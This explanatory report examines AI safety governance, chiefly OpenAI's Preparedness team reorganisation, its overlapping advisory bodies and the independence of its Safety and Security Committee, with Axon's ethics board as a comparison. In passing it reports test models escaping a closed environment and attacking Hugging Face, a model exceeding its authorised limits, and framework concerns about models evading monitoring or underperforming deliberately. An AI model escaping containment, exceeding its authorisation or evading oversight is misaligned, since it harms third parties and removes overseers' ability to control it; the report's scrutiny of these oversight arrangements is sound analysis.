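| OpenAI's AGI Readiness | Unclear | Ended October 2024 | None beyond its head's departure | Economists to the chief economist; others unclear |
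| OpenAI's Mission Alignment | 7 | September 2024 to early 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams; its head became chief futurist |

The teams OpenAI closed did different work, though lists of closures can make them look alike. Gizmodo suggests that Mission Alignment succeeded Superalignment, but Mission Alignment explained the company's purpose, while Superalignment did technical research. Neither was responsible for deciding whether a new model was safe enough to release. Among OpenAI's safety teams, Preparedness came closest to making that decision, so what happened to it matters more.

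### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI established the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in the first version of its rules for severe risks. The team's first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom OpenAI moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI did not announce either change at the time. After Candela left the post, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that OpenAI had brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". In February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to head the team.

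In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety work more broadly. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Engadget noted that the company still had a head of preparedness (*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026).

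A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The timing attracted attention because models OpenAI was testing had just escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But the wider reorganisation had become public before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it was probably not a reaction to the attack.

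OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) printed the same words as other outlets, so the denial comes from a single source, the company.

In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised to readers and wrote that, as it understood the matter, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* but left the original article unchanged beneath it. She admitted she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. An AI-generated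 OECD summary had meanwhile presented the disbanding as fact.

Behind the argument about the word "disbanded", the two accounts agree on a good deal:

- Senior staff in existing teams now have responsibility for separate subjects, such as biological risks and cybersecurity.
- Scandinaro no longer leads the work as a whole. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, which summarises the Financial Times report, he stayed at OpenAI to study AI that can improve itself.
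- The work continues, and neither side claims that OpenAI has stopped testing for severe risks.

OpenAI's statement adds that the subject leaders share a superior, Jain. The Financial Times had not reported this, but nobody has contradicted it.

The team has dissolved if it no longer acts as one unit, meaning that Jain's subject leaders belong to different teams, test separately and report their results upwards individually instead of planning their tests together and signing a joint assessment of each model. This would be true even if the company still called them all "Preparedness". The spokesperson's answer fits either arrangement, because people can have the same boss without working as a team. Outsiders could learn much more from an organisation chart from August, or from the names of those who approved the risk assessment for the next major model.

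On the public evidence, OpenAI dispersed the team's leadership but may have kept a team. The Financial Times had sources inside the company, but Constantin's summary of its report describes the same division by subject that OpenAI described. The two sides may disagree only about what counts as a team. It is also possible that most of the dispersal happened in 2025, when OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams shared the work, and that the team Scandinaro took over in 2026 was already loosely organized.

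### The case for putting safety staff closer to the product

OpenAI's leaders defended the reorganisation as an improvement. Chen told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Montgomery had told Microsoft's ethics staff something similar in 2022.

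The argument has strengths. A separate team that first sees a model shortly before release has little time to fix the problems it finds. A colleague who works alongside the engineers can suggest a different design months earlier, and may hear about a problem that nobody would put in a report. Chen also told staff that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster than before. Reviews that once fitted easily into the schedule could now delay every launch.

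Gizmodo offers a sympathetic reading, that the points at which a company needs safety checks may keep changing in a young industry. It found no direct evidence that OpenAI had used Heidecke's departure to weaken its procedures.

But Chen also said that faster releases had given OpenAI "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". That is as good a reason to keep a central group to coordinate safety staff as it is to put them into product teams. A company can do both, as DeepMind did when an ethics researcher worked alongside the AlphaFold scientists and a separate committee still reviewed the project. The case for embedding safety staff with engineers therefore doesn't justify leaving the central team without a leader.

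### Who still sees the whole risk?

Specialists can each be right about their own subject and still miss a danger that comes from a combination of capabilities. Suppose one specialist finds that a model can break into a computer system if someone guides it through the attack, and judges the risk acceptable. Another finds that the model can work unsupervised for days, but sees no problem because the model is poor at AI research. The model might be able to plan and carry out an attack alone, but neither specialist was looking for that.

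The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework warns that a model with strong cyber abilities and "long-range autonomy", the ability to pursue a task through many steps without human direction, could get around the company's monitoring. OpenAI might then be unable to track any of the other risks.

The framework divides dangerous abilities into two groups. The Tracked Categories, which OpenAI measures for every release the framework covers, are biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Research Categories, which OpenAI does not yet consider ready for regular measurement, are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, undermining safeguards, autonomous replication, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

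The three research leaders OpenAI mentioned in August match the three Tracked Categories, but its statement mentioned nobody for the five Research Categories. Someone may well be responsible for them, perhaps Jain herself. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, models left their test environment and reached the internet as well as breaking into another company's systems, so the incident did not belong to cybersecurity alone. Dividing the work by Tracked Category would be weakest for incidents like this unless someone is responsible for looking across the categories.

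Formally, that is the SAG's task. It brings together leaders from different departments, approves the descriptions of how each tracked ability could cause severe harm, and receives OpenAI's reviews of the Research Categories. But its members depend on others for evidence, and few outsiders know who the members are. Obsolete noted in 2025 that the framework did not name them. The spokesperson identified the chair as Sandhini Agarwal. According to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), she left OpenAI in July 2026. The chair rotates, so she may have handed over the role before then.

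A central team would not have guaranteed a complete view either. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that "I could never really tell what we had promised". This person had left by April 2025, so the complaint predates the latest reorganisation. Preparedness had existed for most of the period it covers, yet at least one employee still could not find out who was doing what.

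### Who signs off?

The reorganisation affected the preparation of evidence more than the right to approve a release. The Preparedness team never had a veto. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership makes the final decisions, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and none of OpenAI's statements about the new structure changes this.

Critics therefore overstate the loss if they suggest that OpenAI removed a group that could have stopped a launch. But although Chen promised safety staff a more direct role in launch decisions, he did not say that they could delay a release, and they can still lose the argument. A cyber specialist in a product team who thinks a model needs another month of tests might have to persuade a manager with a deadline before the SAG hears about it. A separate team could have warned the SAG directly.

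The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it had begun to pause some of its work before the dispute became public. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Much of its research on Astra, a new model with strong cyber abilities, was also paused until security was tightened. OpenAI said it would introduce safeguards earlier in development, which is what the supporters of integration had promised. In September it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the framework and one that no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

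Those decisions were costly for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, so dispersing the leadership of Preparedness had not made OpenAI incapable of restraint. They are less useful for comparing the old structure with the new one, because OpenAI acted after a widely reported attack that would have put any structure under pressure to slow down, and it has not published who proposed the pauses. The new arrangement worked as intended if a subject leader raised the concern and the SAG passed it on. But if senior executives acted only after the attack had become a scandal, the pauses are little evidence of whether the arrangement could catch a problem that nobody outside had noticed.

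### Departures and a return in October 2026

In October, David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic. He argued that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being careful enough and needed safeguards closer to those of aviation or nuclear power. His resignation and essay complicated OpenAI's claim that its safety work had become stronger. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* describes Robinson as the head of the safety department, but Jain held that position.

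Writing safety reports required Robinson to collect results from every team that tested the model, so few people below the SAG would have had a better view of the whole risk. But his essay is a critic's account of a company he had chosen to leave, and a complaint about culture doesn't establish that OpenAI missed a particular danger. Kommersant also reports that OpenAI had earlier dismissed three researchers it accused of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation.

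Later in the month Madry, the first head of Preparedness, announced that he was returning to OpenAI. He had left in May to work on making AI more useful in the economy. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), he now thought that AI progress had entered a different phase in which safety had to become a central priority. He will work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, on the pace of progress and how it should affect the company's strategy. Sam Altman thanked him for agreeing to take charge of the subject.

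Madry's experience would suit him to the job of looking across all the risks, which nobody had visibly held since Scandinaro gave it up. But neither Madry nor Pachocki stated Madry's formal position, and OpenAI issued no separate announcement. If he has no staff and no right to see test results, he will be only a well-known senior adviser. If he gets both and judges the same models as Jain's subject leaders, OpenAI will have two groups doing the same task, and management will have to decide which to believe when they disagree.

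## What happens when a company sets up a second safety body?

Axon, a US maker of Tasers and police body cameras, is a clearer case of duplication than Madry's return to OpenAI. It announced a new ethics council less than three months after most members of its old ethics board resigned. OpenAI's safety bodies, by contrast, exist at the same time, so outsiders need to know what each one does and whose advice counts.

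### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon announced its AI Ethics Board in April 2018. Its members included academics, digital rights advocates and police officers and met twice a year, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. One member, Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told MuckRock that the board could advise but not directly affect policy. Axon promised to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work, Biometric Update reported at the time.

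The board had more influence than Gillula's description suggests. It advised against adding face recognition to body cameras, and in June 2019 Axon pledged to follow the advice, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. In October 2019, after Axon had announced plans to sell automated licence plate readers, the board published a report calling for regulation of the whole industry. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, lists these reports in *Axon AI ethics Board*. It also provided the board's staff, so members did not have to rely on Axon's employees for support.

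The board later spent more than a year on Project ION, a proposed trial of drones carrying Tasers, which disable people with an electric shock. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a pilot study in which police would have used the drones only in limited situations.

A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. In early June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan. Axon would develop Taser drones, place them in schools and other likely targets, and surround those places with cameras that could stream live video. Fortune (2022) reported that a drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop them. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. According to The Markup (2023), the board had never considered Taser drones as a response to mass shootings.

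Some members learned of the plan before the public did and "pleaded with the company to pull back", as they wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), but Smith went ahead. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported his view that the drone could save lives and that the public should be able to discuss the idea.

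Three days after the announcement, Smith paused the project to consult what he called "key constituencies". Nine members still announced their resignations on 6 June. According to The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*, Smith called the resignations unfortunate because Axon had not heard the members' questions directly, though he admitted that the company had moved quickly after Uvalde. His complaint and the members' account can both be true if the members begged Axon not to make the announcement but never had a proper meeting about the school plan.

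Fortune and AI News report that the board had 12 members, which matches the number of votes. Schuett and colleagues say it had 11, but they agree that nine resigned. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so unless the membership changed between the vote and the resignations, at least one person who had been willing to try Taser drones also resigned. The most likely reason is the way Axon made its decision.

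The members accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. They accepted that Axon could reject their advice and had seen it do so before. But they had reviewed a small police trial, and Smith announced a different use of the drone without waiting for their opinion of it. This was a bypass, though Axon could reply that it had only announced an intention and that the pause left time for a review. That reply is weaker because Smith had already promoted the drones to the public as an answer to school shootings, so Axon would have been embarrassed to follow any later advice against them.

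### The council that replaced it

On 1 September 2022 Axon introduced its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council (EEAC) (TMCnet, 2022). Its nine members were all community leaders or academics, according to Police Oracle's *BWV company to form ethics panel to influence product development*. Regina Holloway, an Axon vice-president, said the company wanted "a community voice within our technology".

| | AI Ethics Board | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council |
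|---|---|---|
| Members | 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials in 2022 | 9 community leaders and academics at launch |
| Powers | Advice only | Advice only |
| Reports | Axon promised one or two a year; subjects included face recognition and licence plate readers | Axon offers a year-end report for 2023 |
| Access to products | Axon had committed to consult it; it studied the Taser drone for over a year | A limited number of early-stage products each year |

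The two bodies had the same formal power, but the EEAC had narrower access to products. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the EEAC assesses a limited number of products and "not Axon's complete product line". Schuett and colleagues add that it looks at them "through a racial equity and ethics lens".

These limits make a bypass much harder to prove. When Smith announced the school drones in 2022, the AI Ethics Board could point to a promise he had broken. If Axon announced a similar product today without showing it to the EEAC, the public would lose the same review, but Axon could say it had never promised to show the council everything.

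Axon can make a reasonable case for the new arrangement. A product is easier to change early, before the company has spent much money on it, and people from heavily policed communities may notice harms that professors and former police chiefs would miss. The EEAC also includes members from Britain, where Axon sells cameras. But Axon could have added such people to the existing board, which had taken on three new members about two years earlier, partly to become more diverse.

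The members who resigned could no longer see Axon's plans, although the Policing Project kept helping them publish their findings. The Markup reported in September 2023 that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones. The purchase does not prove that Axon had revived the plan for schools, but the people who had spent a year studying armed drones were no longer on the board to ask about it.

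### OpenAI's overlapping bodies

By late 2026 OpenAI had at least three groups with some role in reviewing or advising on safety, besides the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that can halt a release. Outsiders know a fair amount about the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, but almost nothing about the Mission Advisory Council.

| Body | Date | Who appoints it | What it can decide | What it has published |
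|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | December 2023 | OpenAI's leadership | It reviews risks and makes recommendations; leadership decides | No known reports of its own |
| Mission Advisory Council | Not public; it existed by October 2026 | Not public | Not public | Nothing known |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | October 2025 | OpenAI | Nothing; it advises | No known joint report |

The SAG is the only one of the three with a documented place in the release process. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI said the group's one-year terms were meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives.

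The best public evidence that the Mission Advisory Council exists is *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. Its opening line addresses the council, the SSC and the SAG together "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". As recent insiders, the three probably knew which bodies mattered, but this line is weak evidence of what the council can do. Despite the similar name, no public evidence connects the council with the Mission Alignment team that OpenAI closed earlier that year.

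The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside auditors and to set clear rules for staff who work with other safety organisations. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with directors and senior executives and believed they supported him.

On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders disputed the researchers' account of their dismissal, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that OpenAI had not dismissed them for raising concerns. The statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, did not mention whether any of the three bodies had looked into the matter. The researchers may have written to all three to attract attention,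 or because nobody had told staff which one should hear a complaint like theirs.

Some new groups do not add to the confusion. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes a group of outside advisers that began working with the company in September 2026 on how to review and communicate mathematical results produced by AI. Its subject is distinct enough that it does not duplicate the SAG or the Expert Council.

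### The Expert Council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced the Expert Council on 14 October 2025. Its eight members study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health, and OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally about matters such as parental controls. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy use of AI.

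Within hours, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He also wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world." He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

The council unanimously opposed the plan. Its members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to reach the erotic content. One member, who knew of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the company kept working on the feature anyway. Engadget and The Decoder both relied on the Wall Street Journal, so neither independently confirms the story.

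The warning about children was well founded. At one point OpenAI's age check classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Decoder put the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate could have let through about 12 million.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely, but said it was still coming. The company said it wanted to concentrate on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. The council got a delay, but OpenAI did not publicly say that the council's advice was the reason. The faulty age check alone might have been enough to stop the launch.

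No known rule required OpenAI to consult the council before announcing a product, so Altman did not strictly bypass it. The council's weakness was that it had no clear way to take an objection further. Erotic content is not one of the severe risks that the SAG measures, so the SAG had no obvious duty to take up the case. The SSC might have been able to, since its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that its work covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", according to Fortune (2025). But the role that OpenAI described for the Expert Council did not include a right to refer disputes to the SSC, so even if its eight experts agreed that a product was dangerous, they could appeal only to the managers who wanted to launch it.

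### The case for several layers

Several groups may review the same product for good reasons. Banks and many other large companies divide the work of controlling risk into "three lines of defence", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promoted in 2013 and revised in 2020. Applied to an AI company, it would work as follows:

1. The engineers and managers who build a model are responsible for its risks. They test it, add safeguards and fix the faults they find.
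2. Risk specialists who do not build the model set the standards for these tests, check the results and challenge weak evidence. They usually still report to management.
3. Internal auditors check whether the engineers and the risk specialists are doing their jobs. They report to the board of directors, which makes it harder for management to suppress their findings.

The directors oversee all three groups, while outside auditors and regulators provide further checks.

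Suppose engineers test a new model without internet access and find it safe. A risk specialist points out that customers will be able to connect it to the internet, and asks the engineers to repeat the tests. Some months later, an auditor examines five past launches and finds that in two of them the engineers never repeated the tests. All three dealt with the same risk without duplicating each other's work.

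At OpenAI, the product and research teams correspond to the engineers in this model, the SAG to the risk specialists, and the SSC to the directors. The Expert Council advises management but has no power to check whether anyone follows its advice. The Mission Advisory Council could fit almost anywhere, because its powers are unknown. None of the three bodies in the table clearly does the auditors' job of checking whether the SAG works properly.

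OpenAI has begun to bring in outsiders who might do some of that work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The plan includes procedures for resolving disputes and publishing findings.

Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board could help most where a company has no internal audit. But they warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes. The problem would be worst where the board has time only for a quick check. They suggest that a company make each group's duties clear and give it reasons to do them well.

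A simple calculation shows why the layers need separate sources of information. Imagine three bodies that each miss a dangerous fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If all three bodies read the same test report, and that report omits the fault one time in ten, they will all miss the fault at least one time in ten, no matter how carefully they read. A fourth body reading the same report would hardly help.

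Adding safety bodies can also block more safe models if each body has the power to stop a launch. Three independent bodies that each wrongly reject one safe model in ten would together block about 27 per cent of safe models. Managers who complain about too many committees may therefore be right, and a company that wants fast releases has a legitimate reason to make some of its bodies advisory only.

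### How to tell a useful layer from a weaker replacement

The number of safety bodies says little about how well a company is supervised. Four questions are more informative when a company creates a new one:

- Does it have at least the powers of the old body, for example to delay a release?
- Does it see the same products and test results, and can it ask for more?
- Can it publish its findings if management objects?
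- If both bodies exist and they disagree, which one prevails?

Axon's EEAC has the same powers as the AI Ethics Board had, but its guaranteed access to the company's products is narrower than the access the board's members thought they had. It is also unclear whether the EEAC has a right to publish. The year-end report shows that Axon is willing to release information about the council's work, but not that members could have published a harsh finding against the company's wishes. The AI Ethics Board had issued reports calling for limits on products Axon wanted to sell. Judging by the evidence about access, Axon replaced the board with a weaker council, although the EEAC may better represent the people whom the police stop and search.

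Axon did not have to decide which body would prevail, because most of the old board had left. OpenAI might have to decide if, for instance, the SAG found a model safe but the Expert Council thought it would harm vulnerable users. Requiring releases to wait until the SSC has heard both sides would keep management from picking the answer it preferred. The same rule would help at the invented company Tarnfield, where the Launch Council can otherwise approve a model that the Release Group wants to hold back.

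The questions work less well if the old body was already captured or powerless. A company that replaces a useless committee with an equally useless one has neither weakened nor improved its oversight. Google's 2019 advisory council, for example, never met, so any later panel that met once would have done more. When the old body has such a poor record, it makes more sense to compare the replacement with what the company originally promised.

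## Has OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee kept its independence?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has gained power since its creation in May 2024, when the chief executive was a member and it could only make recommendations. By late 2025 he had left the committee, and OpenAI had promised two state attorneys general that the SSC could halt a release. But the SSC still relies on OpenAI's managers for much of its information, and most of its decisions are secret.

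### From recommendations to delays

The committee's first members were Sam Altman and three other OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Morris reported that they had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes before making recommendations to the full board. Altman could therefore help write the recommendations and then vote on them as a director.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced the SSC's recommendations, which included independent oversight of safety. Altman had been on the committee when it made this recommendation, and he and Taylor left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined D'Angelo and Seligman. The announcement did not mention Altman's departure. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*,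 thought the company wanted to answer concerns about conflicts of interest.

According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could now delay a release, acting with the full board. It would also approve a new safety framework for launches and receive regular reports on tests and on models already in use. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major releases. Members would also have "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams, which could give them a second source of information, but OpenAI did not say whether executives would be present.

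The committee's co-option, the share of its members who joined the board after the chief executive took office, rose from 0.5 to 0.75 when Altman left it. Two of the four original members had joined the board after he became chief executive (Seligman and Taylor), compared with three of the four members from September onward (Kolter, Nakasone and Seligman). Yet the committee had plainly become more independent of him, because on such a small committee it matters more whether the chief executive is a member than when the others joined the board.

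### What the two states obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control of the new company. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, and changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

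Delaware's list of OpenAI's commitments and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) agree on the main points about the SSC:

- It remains a committee of the nonprofit and does not move to the company.
- It oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and can demand safeguards or halt a release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.
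- The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives whatever information the company's directors regularly get, and anything else they get about safety and security.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders. California's memorandum applies the same rule to the SSC's members.

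In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They make those powers harder to remove but give less protection to Kolter's position as chair. The memorandum names him as chair at the time of the restructuring, but it doesn't set his term or limit the nonprofit's freedom to replace him.

The right to information is also limited. It ensures only that Kolter knows what the company's directors know. If managers leave a failed test out of the board's papers, he is no more likely to see it than the directors are.

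Another clause, which may be more useful, requires the company to give the nonprofit staff, research and access to its models, free of charge, when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could therefore ask for engineers and computing power to test a model itself, but it would need the support of the nonprofit's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board.

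The state officials can question OpenAI and take it to court, but they do not approve releases. Under the California memorandum, senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The memorandum doesn't require the SSC to attend these meetings, so officials may hear about its work only from other people.

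OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. The attorney general can hire experts to examine those changes at the nonprofit's expense. Cutting the SSC's authority also requires advance notice, but the memorandum sets no minimum period for it and does not make the nonprofit pay for an expert review.

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A judge could probably establish whether OpenAI had kept Kolter out of a meeting, but would find it much harder to establish that the SSC had cleared a dangerous model for the wrong reasons, because the memorandum doesn't require the committee to publish or explain its decisions.

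Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter. She added, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit." Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, called the outcome a substantial improvement on that plan in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

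### Two boards with nearly the same members

The nonprofit's board formally outranks the company's board, because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them, but the two boards have almost the same members. A compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026) counted ten directors on the nonprofit's board in early September 2026, all of whom except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

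OpenAI had added two of the nine in July: David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the US bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their appointment with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

The table adds Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September, and assumes no other changes to the SSC's membership since September 2024. The commercial ties are those that Not For Private Gain listed before he joined.

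| Nonprofit director | Role on the company's board | Role on the SSC | Commercial tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Director | Left in September 2024 | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Paul Christiano | Observer without a vote | Member | Not assessed |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Member | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Director | None | None listed |
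| Zico Kolter | Observer | Chair | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Member | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Director | None | His investment firm is a partner in an AI data-centre fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Member | None listed |
| Bret Taylor | Director | Left in September 2024 | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| David Vélez | Director | None | Runs Nubank, a customer |
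| Robin Vince | Director | None | Runs BNY, a customer |

Six of the ten directors whom Not For Private Gain assessed had a commercial tie, but only one of them, D'Angelo, was on the committee. By this measure the committee is more independent than the full board. Having a customer on the committee isn't necessarily bad for safety. D'Angelo may want OpenAI's next model quickly, but a faulty one would harm his own users.

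The overlap is a greater problem for the board as a whole. If the SSC halted a model and the company resisted, the nonprofit could replace the company's directors, but nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

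OpenAI could answer that shared directors know the company better than outsiders would, and that the law binds them to the mission on safety matters whichever board they sit on. The California memorandum also requires annual training on their duties to each board, though one of the trainers is the company's chief compliance officer.

The nonprofit has a financial interest in the company too. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, according to CalMatters, and Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A delay that lowered the company's value would leave the nonprofit with less money for its charitable work. Directors who believe this money also serves the mission may find that loss hard to ignore.

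The attorneys general obtained one remedy for the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's. Delaware's version gives the nonprofit a year from the restructuring to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board. Delaware Public Media misreported this as a requirement to add two independent members to the SSC. Christiano's appointment met Delaware's requirement about seven weeks before the deadline.

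California's wording differs slightly, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano counts if "current" refers to the end of the year allowed for compliance. If it refers to October 2025, he doesn't, and one of the directors at that time should have left the company's board. Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI in its review but asked only for a second director who served on the nonprofit's board alone.

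### Which releases has the committee reviewed?

The Safety and Security Committee's first known review of a model was of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason through problems before answering. In September 2024 the company announced that the committee had reviewed the criteria for releasing o1 and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI did not say whether the committee had asked for changes.

For more than a year afterwards, outsiders could not tell whether the SSC had ever used its power. When O'Brien asked Kolter in autumn 2025 whether the committee had halted a release or demanded safeguards, he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

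Kolter was more forthcoming when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other delays had followed from the committee's requests for more data before its final review. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that he recalled no pushback from the company.

Kolter's testimony about the delays is the best evidence that the SSC does real work. He was under oath and had direct knowledge, though he also had an interest in showing that his committee was effective. He did not identify the models or explain what worried the members, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays lasted days or months. He also spoke of requesting delays, although the agreements allow the SSC to require them. A request that management accepts doesn't show whether the committee could get its way if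 management refused.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, days after rating it "Critical" for cybersecurity. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, describes the Safety and Security Committee as having the final say on releases like Astra, but does not report that the committee approved this one. The committee may have examined the evidence and voted, or it may just not have objected. No committee vote or statement on Astra has come to light.

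The SSC had few published rules to rely on. *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. The company rated Astra Critical without having made the update. It had announced some protections, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, but the committee's members would have had to judge for themselves whether these were enough.

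Later in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. It is unclear whether management or the SSC made the decision. If managers made it alone, it is evidence of their caution but little evidence of the committee's independence. They might also have shelved the release because they expected the SSC to object, in which case the committee's power influenced the decision without a vote.

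### Paul Christiano joins

Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether a model could threaten its makers. He later joined the US government's AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

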